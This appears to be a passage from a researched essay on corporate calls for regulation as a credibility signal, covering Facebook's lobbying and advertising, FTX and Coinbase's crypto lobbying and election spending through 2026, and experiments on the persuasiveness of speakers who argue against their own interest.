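The Honest Ads Act, introduced in October 2017, would have made platforms keep public copies of political advertisements and show who paid for them. In March 2018 Zuckerberg said that Facebook supported most of it. But Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook’s battle to kill the Honest Ads Act* reported that, according to congressional aides, Facebook's lobbyists were trying to stop the bill. One aide said they argued that Congress didn't need to pass it because Facebook already complied voluntarily with most of it, a clear example of forestalling.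 Facebook endorsed the bill the following month, in the week Zuckerberg testified to Congress, according to Ottenfeld's *Here’s what the Honest Ads Act would and would not do*. By 2019 Facebook had built its own archive, so complying with the law would have cost it much less.

Facebook's position on privacy changed in a similar way. In 2013, it lobbied hard over the proposal that became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Computer Weekly's *Facebook asked George Osborne to influence EU data protection law*, based on internal documents, describes how Facebook executive Sheryl Sandberg hoped to use the British finance minister's worries about the cost. Zuckerberg later wanted more countries to copy the GDPR. By then, Facebook already had to comply with it in Europe. Daphne Keller, who studied platform regulation at Stanford, told The Markup that many American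 firms without that experience would have to invest heavily to survive an investigation under such a law. Copying the GDPR elsewhere would therefore have raised rivals' costs, whether or not Facebook intended that.

Damian Collins, a British member of Parliament whose committee had been trying to question Zuckerberg for months, said in response to the article that Zuckerberg should start by accepting the committee's invitation. IT Pro's *‘Worldwide GDPR’ part of Mark Zuckerberg’s manifesto for tech regulation* noted that Facebook had recently been in trouble in the same four areas. This overlap is a reason to suspect the company's motives, but one would also expect it if Facebook had learned where rules were missing.

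### The policy paper and Brussels

In February 2020 Zuckerberg went to Europe to argue for regulation in person. He said regulation would help create trust, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg calls for more regulation of online content*. He also wrote that good rules "may hurt Facebook's business in the near term", as Fortune (2020) reported, in effect claiming to argue against his own interest. Readers could compare this claim with the policy paper Facebook published on 17 February.

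*Charting a Way Forward* (Bickert, 2020) discussed rules for countries other than the United States. Governments could require procedures, such as a way for users to report posts and appeal removals. They could set targets, such as removing hate speech within 24 hours, or list legal speech that platforms must take down. Facebook preferred that governments require procedures. It opposed treating platforms as publishers, because platforms would then have to approve every post in advance.

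Bickert's best argument was that companies can be penalized for improving when they are held to targets. Suppose Facebook removes 90 terrorist posts, each one day after it appears, then builds a tool that finds and removes ten more, each two years old. The average time to removal rises from one day to about 74, even though the site now has fewer terrorist posts. Bickert wrote that Facebook's average had gone up considerably for this reason, and that a penalty would have discouraged it from building such a tool.

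Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, met Zuckerberg that day and was unimpressed. "It's not for us to adapt to this company," he told reporters (quoted in EU DisinfoLab's *A European approach to the digital transformation*). He also complained that the paper did not mention Facebook's market dominance (Computing's *EU dismisses Zuckerberg's proposed rules for online content regulation*). In a live debate in May, he told Zuckerberg that if they could not find a way, "we will regulate, of course" (Bloomberg's *EU Tech Chief Threatens Facebook’s Zuckerberg With Regulation*, 2020). The health groups that bargained with Philip Morris needed its support to get a bill through Congress, but Breton's colleagues were already drafting EU legislation, so he had less reason to be grateful for an offer of help.

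Some academics took the paper more seriously. The legal scholar evelyn douek wrote in Lawfare that Facebook's motive was obvious but that the paper was still a constructive step, and elsewhere called its concerns "real and difficult". Just Security's *An Ambitious Reading of Facebook’s Content Regulation White Paper* argued that some of the options, if governments pursued them fully, would be a "moonshot" for holding platforms to account. The argument about averages is sound whatever Facebook's motive.

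### "Updated internet regulations"

The advertisements were much vaguer. A typical one said that Congress had last passed comprehensive internet regulations in 1996 and that it was time to update them. Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook Launches P.R. Blitz Ahead of Zuckerberg Testimony* tracked ten Washington insider newsletters for five weeks in early 2021 and counted 56 of these ads, at least one every working day. People who searched Google for "Facebook antitrust" also saw a link to Facebook's page on regulation.

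Facebook ran the message on its own site too. The Markup collected the feeds of about 1,800 volunteers and found that Facebook had aimed the message at users interested in politics, and often at those likely to engage with liberal content. Erin Simpson, who worked on technology policy at a Washington think tank, saw it on the key-copying machine. "It's taunting me," she said. She thought Facebook was "just reading the tea leaves" and wanted credibility when Congress wrote a law.

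Facebook's television advertisements showed young people born in 1996. Townhall's *The Nightmare That Would Have Been President Kamala Harris* (2021), a conservative column, mocked the young people for lecturing viewers who remembered dial-up. CreativeFuture (2021), a creative-industry group, asked readers whether they believed Facebook and answered "We don't!" Scholars at the Internet Governance Project objected that the advertisements were false, because the 1996 act reformed telecommunications and plenty of internet regulation had followed it. In its own fact sheet, Facebook boasts of supporting a 2018 law against online sex trafficking that changed part of the 1996 rules.

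The same newsletters carried 35 messages from American Edge, a Facebook-backed advocacy group, warning that the United States could lose its technological lead to China. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, gave the group $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. American Edge later campaigned against antitrust bills. It is consistent for a company to want rules on content and oppose a law that might break it up, but few readers of the newsletters would have known that Facebook was funding both messages. AdImpact found that by May 2022 Facebook's new advertisements had dropped the call for regulation and described its own privacy practices.

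### Liability for users' posts

Zuckerberg made his most specific request in March 2021. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg (2021) proposed that platforms should keep this protection for certain kinds of unlawful content only if they could show that they had adequate systems to find and remove it. Platforms with such systems would not be liable for a particular post they missed. An outside body would define "adequate" according to a platform's size.

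Facebook could already show such systems, since it had more than 35,000 people working on safety and security. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, said Zuckerberg knew the change would make it "vastly harder for new startups to challenge his cash cow" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Statement Mark Zuckerberg’s Proposal to Roll Back Section 230*). EFF, a digital rights group, called the proposal "self-serving and cynical". Both had long defended Section 230, so Facebook's support for changing it mainly gave them a new argument. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to change the law, did not trust Zuckerberg either. She said reform would hit Facebook whatever its chief executive wanted.

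Facebook answered the charge that regulation would hurt its small rivals by saying that they could have lighter requirements. At the hearing, Jack Dorsey of Twitter, a much smaller company, objected that it would be hard to separate large platforms from small ones (Quartz's *Jack Dorsey is leaving Mark Zuckerberg to fight Section 230 alone*). Aaron Mackey, a lawyer at EFF, told The Markup that even a sliding scale of requirements would push every growing service towards Facebook's way of working.

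Techdirt, a technology blog that opposed the change, reported that a Facebook lobbyist had told its author "point blank" that the company supported an earlier change to Section 230 because Congress would otherwise have passed something worse. If Facebook still reasoned this way in 2021, it expected a new law either way and was choosing which one to support.

Roll Call's *Section 230 changes will be elusive despite pressure on tech CEOs* (2021) noted that Zuckerberg's proposal resembled the leading bipartisan bill, by Senators Brian Schatz and John Thune. The bill would also have prevented Section 230 from blocking civil claims by federal agencies, a change Zuckerberg did not request in his testimony.

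Keller offered the most sympathetic explanation of why Facebook wanted rules. If a user moves a list of friends to a service that requires real names, friends who use pseudonyms may be exposed. A platform can be accused of violating privacy if it allows this and of trapping its customers if it forbids it. "They just want someone to decide," she said. This would explain why Facebook asked for a law and then fought over its terms, though it probably fits data portability better than liability, where Facebook had a clear preference. If Keller was right, Facebook should also have helped legislators write the details. But Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced several bills on technology companies, told The Markup that Facebook's "proactive engagement has been limited" and that it continued to sponsor groups that undermined regulatory proposals. Facebook spent nearly $20 million on federal lobbying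 in 2020, so it could have afforded to do more.

### The polls

American support for regulating technology companies was growing before Zuckerberg's article. In a survey for Axios in late 2018, 55% feared that the government would not do enough to regulate large technology companies, 15 points more than a year earlier, according to 9to5Mac. In 2021 a Morning Consult poll found that more than three-quarters of Democrats and over half of Republicans would support a law holding platforms accountable for misinformation about COVID-19.

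The most detailed figures on Facebook itself come from a YouGov poll of 2,048 adults, analysed in *Public Perceptions of Technology Companies and Possible Government Actions* (Brady and Rivers, 2022). The paper gives the poll's date as July 2022, but the paper was published four months before that, so July 2021 is more likely. That would put the poll after months of heavy advertising. In the poll, 12% trusted Facebook to protect personal data and 45% did not, while 24% had a positive impression of the company and 31% a negative one. Facebook was the only one of five technology companies that more people wanted to break up (41%) than to leave whole (29%).

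None of these polls included questions about the advertisements or compared people who had seen them with people who had not, so they measure general distrust. Facebook's ratings might have been worse without the campaign, or the campaign might have reminded people why they were angry. Twitter, which had urged Congress to leave Section 230 alone, also did badly, with 6% trusting it on data and 34% not. Philip Morris, by contrast, asked the same people for their opinion before and after telling them about its position. Facebook was also buying space in newsletters for congressional staff, whose opinions would hardly register in a national sample of 2,048 adults.

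## Crypto exchanges: FTX and Coinbase

Facebook already had a bad reputation when it began running ads calling for regulation. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had a very good one, partly because he seemed so willing to accept regulation. He lost that reputation within about ten days in November 2022, when customers discovered that FTX no longer had all their money. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, had asked for new rules four months earlier and was still asking in 2026.

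FTX and Coinbase both ran markets where people trade digital currencies such as bitcoin, and held their customers' money and coins. Much of the argument was about which federal agency should supervise them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks and bonds and requires detailed disclosure from issuers. The much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees contracts on goods such as oil and wheat.

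### FTX in Washington

Bankman-Fried founded FTX with Gary Wang in 2019, according to the House Financial Services Committee staff memo *Investigating the Collapse of FTX, Part I* (2022). He testified to the same committee in December 2021, alongside executives from five other crypto companies, including Coinbase (SIFMA's *HFSC Crypto CEOs Hearing*). In *Testimony of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2021), he offered members "information and insights into the digital-asset industry". He spoke as an expert on a business that few of them knew well, and his statement could not show them whether his accounts were honest.

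In August 2022 Senators Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the CFTC authority over trading in bitcoin and similar coins. The bill would also have required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. Bankman-Fried became one of its best-known supporters.

Sam Bankman-Fried's support for the bill looked like a costly signal, because an exchange that was secretly using its customers' money could not have obeyed the bill's rule protecting that money. But the rule was not an immediate threat to FTX. Congress might never pass the bill, the CFTC would need time to write rules, and FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas, largely out of reach of US regulators. Supporting the bill made FTX look safe right away, which it needed even more than an honest exchange does, because its fraud depended on customers leaving their deposits in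 place.

On 19 October 2022 Bankman-Fried published suggested standards for the crypto industry to follow until Congress acted. The most disputed part concerned decentralised finance (DeFi), software that lets people trade without a company holding their money. He wanted programmers to stay free to write the code, but suggested that anyone who ran a website offering it to ordinary American investors might need a financial licence. Other crypto entrepreneurs, including Erik Voorhees, the founder of the exchange ShapeShift, accused him of giving up what made the technology worthwhile. DeFi competed with FTX, so a licence requirement would have raised its rivals' costs. DeFi users usually keep control of their own coins, so a DeFi service could not have secretly lent them out, as FTX was doing with its customers' deposits.

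The anger of one rival, Changpeng Zhao, mattered a great deal. On 6 November Zhao, the head of the larger exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its holding of FTX's own digital token, and added that he would not support people who lobbied against others in the industry behind their backs. Reporters had just revealed that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, relied heavily on the same token, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. *Sam Bankman-Fried realizes that his Twitter war with rival CZ could have* (Kopytoff, 2022) reports that Bankman-Fried later called his public quarrel with Zhao "not a good strategic move on my part". Zhao also had commercial reasons to sell, so the lobbying may have been only an excuse.

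### "Just PR"

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried stepped down. Four days later, Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, asked him in an exchange of messages whether his talk about regulation had been "just PR too". The technology writer Molly White quotes his answer: "yeah just PR", followed by "fuck regulators" and the complaint that they "don't protect customers at all". After Vox published the messages, he said he had not meant them to be public, according to The Block (2022). Within hours he wrote on Twitter that it was "really hard to be a regulator". *Bankman-Fried Praises Regulators* (CoinDesk, 2022) notes the contrast.

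Researchers had to search an archive for Philip Morris's private reasons, but Bankman-Fried gave his in messages to a reporter within a week of his company's failure. The messages show that he had no faith in regulators by then, but they don't prove that he felt the same in December 2021. He also complained that regulators have "only one toggle", to do more or do less, and an honest critic of government could hold that view. The new management's findings in the accounts are better evidence of his motives.

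John Ray, the bankruptcy specialist who took over, told the House committee on 13 December that FTX was a case of "old-fashioned embezzlement" (News From The States' *FTX failure divides lawmakers on how tough to get with crypto regulation*). SIFMA's *HFSC FTX Hearing* (2022) records Ray's testimony that the company had no internal controls and had mixed its assets together. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

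Reporters quickly changed how they described Sam Bankman-Fried. In the summer of 2022, Fortune put him on its cover and asked whether he was the next Warren Buffett. In the same magazine that November, Roberts (2022) wrote of "accounting shenanigans" and a "pathway to prison" in *The founder of FTX is unraveling before our eyes*.

Some legislators took longer to criticize Sam Bankman-Fried. In early December Maxine Waters, the Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, was still thanking him for having "been candid" about what happened, according to The Washington Times (2022), which described him as a major Democratic donor. Waters wanted him to testify, so her courtesy may have been tactical. Police in the Bahamas arrested him the day before the hearing, and Waters then said she hoped he would be held accountable. According to White's (2022) *Livetweets of the December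 13, 2022 House Financial Services Committee hearing*, Patrick McHenry, a Republican who had also received FTX donations, was sorry to miss the chance to "hear his lies".

### Coinbase's petition

Coinbase petitioned the SEC in July 2022 for rules designed for digital assets, arguing that the existing ones did not fit how these assets work (Winston & Strawn's *U.S. Appeals Court Orders the SEC to Revisit Digital Asset Rulemaking* (2025)). It had a point, since a stock exchange can generally list only securities whose issuers have registered with the SEC and file regular reports, and many coins have no company behind them that could do this.

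The SEC thought its existing rules were adequate, and in June 2023 it sued Coinbase for operating an exchange without registering. In the agency's view, Coinbase was violating those rules while asking for new ones. As with Philip Morris and the FDA, the company's call for regulation was also an attempt to escape stricter rules.

In December 2023 the SEC refused Coinbase's petition in a single paragraph. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Demands Greater Clarity From SEC Regarding Digital Asset Regulation* (2025) lists the SEC's reasons: it disagreed that current law was "unworkable", it had other priorities, and it preferred to proceed in small steps. Coinbase asked a federal appeals court to overturn the refusal.

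The Third Circuit ruled in January 2025 that the SEC had poorly explained its refusal to write the crypto rules Coinbase wanted, calling the refusal "conclusory and insufficiently reasoned" (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Wrongly Refused Crypto Rules, Court Says in Coinbase Case* (2025)). Courts review such refusals very deferentially (Kramer Levin's *Third Circuit Chides SEC for Terse Refusal to Engage in Crypto Rulemaking*) and rarely fault an agency for them. But the judges did not order the SEC to write any rules, and they rejected Coinbase's broader arguments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *3rd Circuit Rules for Coinbase* (2025) still counted the decision as a win for the company on balance. The ruling did not settle whether Coinbase's rules would have been good for investors.

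A month later, after the 2024 election had put Donald Trump in office and brought new leaders to the SEC, the agency dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase.

### Spending on elections

By then the industry had become one of the biggest corporate spenders in American politics. It spent mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Schwartz (2026), in *Why Coinbase split with Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto industry*, puts the industry's spending on the 2024 election at nearly $250 million and names Coinbase and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as its most powerful voices. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, puts it at $130 million. The larger figure probably includes money that the committees raised but did not spend that year.

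This spending was aimed at a different audience from Facebook's advertisements. Fairshake's commercials rarely mentioned crypto, so voters could hardly tell that they were hearing from an industry that wanted a law, but legislators could. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Such spending is a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, and it shows that the industry badly wanted something, but it is very weak evidence about whether the public should want it too.

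Crypto committees spent about $170 million on the 2026 midterms, with $125.5 million going to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats. A spokesman for Fairshake, one of the committees, claimed victory in 86 of the 93 races it had entered. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races, and that about half of its $154.5 million had backed losers. The worst defeat was in Ohio, where the committees spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican Jon Husted and another $24 million opposing the Democrat, Brown, who won (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). It was a Democratic year, so the result may not reveal much about crypto, but legislators now have less reason to fear the industry's money.

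### The 2025 stablecoin law

In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first big law the industry had asked for. It covers stablecoins, digital coins that companies promise to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every coin. Outsiders can check a rule like that much more easily than a promise to behave responsibly. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, praised the law as a "light-touch approach", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

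The law barred issuers from paying interest on stablecoins, but banks said it left a gap. An issuer that earns 4% on its reserves makes $40 a year on $1,000 of coins. It can't pay that to the holder, but it can share the money with an exchange, which can pay the holder a "reward". *Landmark crypto bill on knife's edge as Coinbase CEO pulls support* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that banks feared losing deposits to such rewards. Coinbase offered them on the stablecoin USDC, and stablecoins brought it $355 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly a fifth of its revenue.

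### The market-structure bill

The industry wanted a second law, the Clarity Act, much more. It would have divided supervision of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, giving the CFTC most of it. The House passed a version in July 2025. The Senate's version included a bipartisan compromise that limited stablecoin rewards, and two senators then proposed an amendment to limit them further.

On 14 January 2026, the evening before a Senate committee was due to vote on a crypto market-structure bill, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, withdrew the company's support for it. He wrote that the draft was "materially worse than the current status quo" and that "we'd rather have no bill than a bad bill" (Bloomberg Law's *Armstrong Pulls Support for Crypto Market-Structure Bill* (2026)). The Block's *Coinbase pulled support for Senate crypto legislation* (2026) lists his objections, including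 those about DeFi, digital versions of company shares and the SEC's powers. About five hours later the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, announced a "brief pause" (PYMNTS's *Crypto Leaders Call for Negotiations as Senate Postpones Markup of Crypto Bill*). Scott may have lacked the votes in any case, according to two people Schwartz interviewed.

Other companies that had asked for the same law disagreed with Coinbase. The co-chief executive of Kraken, another exchange, supported the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund. Neither depended on stablecoin rewards as much as Coinbase did. Patrick Witt, Trump's crypto adviser, argued that the industry should accept the bill to forestall a Democratic one, saying it would "hate a future Dem version even more". The midterm results later supported his warning.

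Coinbase's withdrawal of support for the bill is some evidence that its earlier support was more than public relations, though it is also easy to read as a sign that the company wanted regulation only while regulation was profitable. A company that only wanted to be seen asking for rules could have kept praising the bill, much as Exxon kept its position on a carbon tax. Coinbase had read the bill closely enough to find the provisions that would hurt it, and it was willing to annoy the White House over them.

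By the summer Armstrong was campaigning for the bill again. In August he argued that it would protect users from another FTX (CBS News' *Coinbase CEO says CLARITY Act will protect crypto users* (2026)). Rules on customers' assets would address what Ray had found, but only at exchanges under American supervision, and FTX's main exchange was abroad. In September NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) quoted Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack: "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated."

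Critics replied that the industry had chosen the CFTC to avoid close scrutiny, but industry executives denied this. Democrats also wanted the bill to stop politicians, including the president, from profiting from crypto, because the Trump family had a large crypto business. On 15 September the bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. The dispute over the Trump family makes the vote a poor measure of what senators thought of Coinbase.

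Armstrong had already told CNBC that the bill's failure would also be "a good outcome", because the SEC and the CFTC were ready to write rules themselves (CryptoDesk's *Coinbase's CEO Says Crypto Wins Either Way* (2026)). Both agencies now had leaders the industry liked. After the vote, he added that the law would have brought more competition from Wall Street (International Business Times' *The CLARITY Act Failed In The Senate* (2026)). If so, Coinbase had supported a bill that would partly have hurt it. But Armstrong had just lost the vote, so he had good reason to tell shareholders that the loss had advantages.

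The bill is now "finished in its current form", according to the newsletter *8 questions I'm watching right now* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's sharpest critics, will probably chair the Senate committee that handles it. *Krypto hat seinen grossen Moment vergeigt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the industry had begun arguing over who was to blame, with Armstrong at the centre.

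### What an audience could have checked

| Check | FTX | Coinbase |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Private company, with no duty to publish them | Listed company that reports to investors every quarter |
| Text it backed | The 2022 Senate bill, and its own standards | The GENIUS Act, and some drafts of the Clarity Act |
| Regulator it preferred | The CFTC | Petitioned the SEC, then backed a law favouring the CFTC |

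Reading the bills would not have exposed FTX's theft. The 2022 bill contained the protection FTX's customers needed, and both honest and dishonest companies preferred the CFTC, so that preference could show only that a company wanted gentler supervision.

The two exchanges differed only in their financial accounts. Anyone could see from Coinbase's quarterly reports how much it earned from stablecoins, and so predict which clause of a bill it would oppose. Outside firms had audited some of FTX's companies, but Ray said after taking over that he had serious doubts about the results. A legislator in 2021 could still have asked who held the customers' assets, and whether an independent custodian would confirm it. Bankman-Fried could have lied in reply, but a specific lie to Congress would have been riskier than expressing general support for regulation.

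### Did FTX discredit the others?

One company's fraud could plausibly damage similar companies' requests for regulation, since an audience that has just seen a fraudster make such a request will think this is more common. There is little evidence that this happened in Congress. News From The States reported that members at the December 2022 hearing seemed to interpret the scandal according to their existing views on crypto. According to SIFMA's summary, both parties agreed that the industry needed regulation, and a bipartisan group blamed the SEC for failing to protect customers. FTX's collapse ruined its founder, who had asked for a crypto law, but it seems to have strengthened the case for one.

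The Stabenow–Boozman bill died, and its association with Bankman-Fried can't have helped. But the Congress considering it had only weeks left when FTX collapsed, and DeFi companies had opposed the bill before FTX came under suspicion. None of the SEC's three reasons for refusing Coinbase's petition concerned the honesty of crypto companies. Within three years of the collapse, Congress passed a law the industry wanted.

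The effect on the public is harder to isolate. Crypto prices had crashed months before FTX failed, and many people turned against the industry that year because they had lost money. Public demand for rules was still strong in March 2026, when YouGov found that 60% wanted more regulation of crypto. Despite that demand, Coinbase could not get enough votes six months later for the bill it preferred.

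## Experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest

In every case so far, a company's call for regulation coincided with other events. Philip Morris backed federal control of tobacco while it was running its image campaign, admitting that smoking caused disease and defending itself in court, so nobody can say how much the call itself affected its ratings. Companies also choose when to call for regulation, often after a scandal or when a law looks likely. Any difference in ratings between companies that asked for rules and those that kept quiet would therefore mostly reflect which companies were in trouble.

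In an experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups the same statement with one detail changed, such as who makes it, so any difference in the answers comes from that detail or from chance. The poll in which Philip Morris told people that it supported FDA regulation had no such comparison. The pollsters asked the same people twice, and some may have softened their answers because they could guess what the pollsters hoped to hear.

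Experiments have the weakness of being artificial. Many of those on arguing against interest tested students' reactions to fictional speakers, and few involved companies.

### A criminal asks for tougher courts

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published the classic experiment in 1966. Participants read a newspaper interview with either a career criminal, Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, or a respected public official. In some versions the speaker argued that courts and prosecutors should have more power, and in others that they should have less. When Napolitano argued for less power, readers moved slightly toward the opposite view, but when he argued for more, he was about as persuasive as the official.

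A speaker with a terrible reputation can be as persuasive as a respected one when he argues against his own interest. A tobacco company might gain credibility the same way, but Napolitano had nothing to gain from tougher courts, whereas Philip Morris expected to benefit considerably from FDA regulation. A closer parallel would be a criminal who argued for longer sentences because his rivals would serve most of them.

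### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

Psychologists explain the effect by how listeners judge why a speaker said something. If a cigarette company says its product is safe, listeners can't tell whether it says so because that is true or because it wants to sell cigarettes, so they give the statement little weight. If the company says its product is deadly, the statement goes against its interest in selling, so listeners infer that the facts must have been strong enough to outweigh that interest. This reasoning is an informal version of Bayes' rule.

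In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this explanation with a story about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. Wood describes the set-up in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), which Eagly supervised. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. The researchers varied whether he had been linked with industry or with environmental interests, and whether he spoke to the company's workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

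The lawyer's past could make listeners suspect what Eagly and her colleagues called knowledge bias, meaning that he believed what he said but had a distorted picture of the facts. His audience could make them suspect reporting bias, meaning that he knew the truth but would not say it to that crowd. Listeners thought that a former environmentalist who defended the river was sincere but not necessarily right, while a candidate who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere. Both were less persuasive than a candidate who had defied expectations.

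The usual charge against tobacco companies is reporting bias, and most American smokers in the 2009–2010 survey agreed with it. Knowledge bias fits a company whose engineers sincerely overrate their product. A company can overcome either suspicion by conceding something the suspected bias would have kept it from saying.

The effect of the lawyer's audience is relevant to calls for regulation because companies often make them to people who already want rules. An executive who tells a Senate committee that the industry needs a law is like the candidate defending the river in front of environmentalists. The same words would be more persuasive if the executive said them to shareholders or to a trade association that opposed the law. Theodore Vail of AT&T did accept regulation in front of his shareholders, but he also told them that it would reduce opposition to mergers.

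For the thesis, Wood recruited 487 women studying psychology and set aside the 120 who had no opinion either way on pornography. In the main experiment, 288 of the rest read two interviews with a student, "Jim H." In one he gave his views on free speech, and in the other he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus. His arguments were factual, citing Scandinavian figures that showed sex crimes had fallen since pornography became legal in one version and risen in the other. Wood and Eagly published a study of this design in 1981. Lai (1991), in *The Effects of Discrepancy, Disconfirmation, and Cognitive Elaboration on Attitude Change*, reports that readers thought a speaker less biased and found him more persuasive when his position did not fit his background, because they believed that the evidence had persuaded him.

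Wood expected the effect to have a limit. If a speaker's position is very different from the listener's, the listener may refuse to believe that facts could lead anyone to that position and look for another explanation. An audience that thinks a proposed law is absurd might therefore treat a company's support for it as proof of a hidden motive, even if the law would clearly hurt the company.

Earlier experiments had not always produced the effect. In a 1968 experiment, Koeske and Crano found that a speaker who took the predictable side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker listeners knew nothing about. Wood suspected that some researchers had failed to create the expectation they meant to break, since few had checked what their participants expected. Companies face the same uncertainty, because they rarely know what their audience thinks is in the company's interest.

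### Trust, or a closer look at the arguments

A speaker who breaks an expectation may gain trust, or may only make people look harder at the arguments. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) argued that which happens depends on whether the speaker goes against their own interest or their group's.

In their first experiment, 66 students at Ohio State University read the opening of a letter about who should receive a scholarship. The writer was a Black student whose parents had not attended his university. In some versions the scholarship would go to one person, and he recommended either himself or another finalist. In others it would go to a group, and he recommended either minority students or the children of alumni. The readers, all of whom were white and none of whom were children of alumni, rated his trustworthiness and their own surprise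 from −3 to +3.

| Whom the writer recommended | Trust in the writer | Readers' surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Himself | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Another student | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| His own group | 1.36 | −1.26 |
| Another group | 0.87 | 1.56 |

Readers trusted the writer more when he gave up the scholarship for another student. When he recommended a group other than his own, they were just as clearly surprised but did not trust him more. The small fall in trust in the table could easily be chance, and a follow-up with 48 participants found almost identical trust in writers who supported their own group (1.38) and writers who did not (1.42). Petty and colleagues think readers saw someone who argued against his own group as both unselfish and disloyal.

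The second experiment measured how carefully people read, on the reasoning that strong arguments should persuade attentive readers more than weak ones. Another 288 students read an article proposing free tuition for members of one group in return for work for the university. Some versions gave strong arguments, such as that the savings would pay for outstanding professors, and others gave weak ones, such as that they would pay for shrubbery. When the author supported his own group, the plan's average rating out of 9 was almost the same with strong arguments (5.04) as with weak ones (4.83). When he supported another group, the ratings were 5.94 and 4.65, so taking the surprising position helped him only when his arguments were strong.

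The change came from people who, according to a standard questionnaire, don't particularly enjoy thinking hard. Those who do enjoy it distinguished good arguments from bad ones whoever was speaking. Supporting the other group made the plan more popular when the author was Black but not when he was a white child of alumni. This difference puzzled the researchers, whose theory had not predicted it.

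In a 1995 experiment by Priester and Petty, readers trusted a speaker more when the speaker argued against a personal interest. They then distinguished less between strong and weak arguments, because they saw less need to check them. If a company gains trust by calling for regulation, people may therefore also read the bill it supports less carefully. That would be good for the company and bad for the public if the bill contained something like the preemption clause that Philip Morris left out of its white paper.

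It isn't clear which kind of speaker a company resembles. An audience may see Facebook as one actor giving up its own advantage, or Mark Zuckerberg as a member of a group, arguing for something that would hurt his colleagues and investors. The scholarship experiments suggest that an audience with the second view would examine the proposal more closely but trust him no more. Participants in those experiments also had no stake in who won, unlike rivals, employees and campaigners, who usually have a strong interest in what a company proposes.

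### What the audience concludes about the product

Listeners may also change their minds about the danger itself. Earlier studies had often confused how far a speaker's position is from the listener's own with how far it is from what the listener expected the speaker to say. Lai's thesis distinguished the two. Participants read about a judge sentencing a man for armed robbery. They learned the guideline, which was ten years, and the judge's usual sentence, then read that the judge had imposed 10, 22.5 or 50 years. Fifty years is equally far from the guideline whoever imposes it, but it is much more surprising from a judge who averages ten years than from one who averages fifty.

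Readers' views of the right sentence mainly followed the sentence the judge gave. A sentence that was surprising from that judge instead affected how they rated this case compared with other armed robberies. If a lenient judge imposes a severe sentence, the crime must have been unusually bad.

When a company that has fought every previous rule asks for one, audiences may conclude that this product is worse than its others, just as they might infer a serious crime when a lenient judge gives a long sentence. The comparison is loose, because a company may benefit from the rule it requests, while a judge gains nothing from a long sentence.

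The study closest to that situation is by Jon Krosnick, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo, who looked at how people respond when tobacco companies themselves say that smoking causes lung cancer. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2014), in *Is Corporate Environmentalism Profitable?*, cite its finding that people were more likely to believe the claim when it came from the companies, but don't give the size of the effect. The finding concerns beliefs about cigarettes and doesn't show that anyone came to trust the companies. It does suggest that a distrusted industry can convince people that its own product is dangerous, and therefore that an honest admission of danger harms the company somewhat even if it earns no goodwill.

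### Tests outside the laboratory

More recent work has found the same pattern with real politicians, whose interests listeners know. Adam Berinsky tested corrections of the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A rebuttal worked best when it came from a Republican politician, who stood to gain from the rumour. It made people of both parties more willing to reject the rumour.

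In a 2011 study, Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight tested the idea without an experiment, using newspaper endorsements in American presidential elections. Endorsements influenced readers less when the paper leaned toward the candidate's party than when it was neutral or leaned the other way, apparently because readers allowed for the paper's politics.

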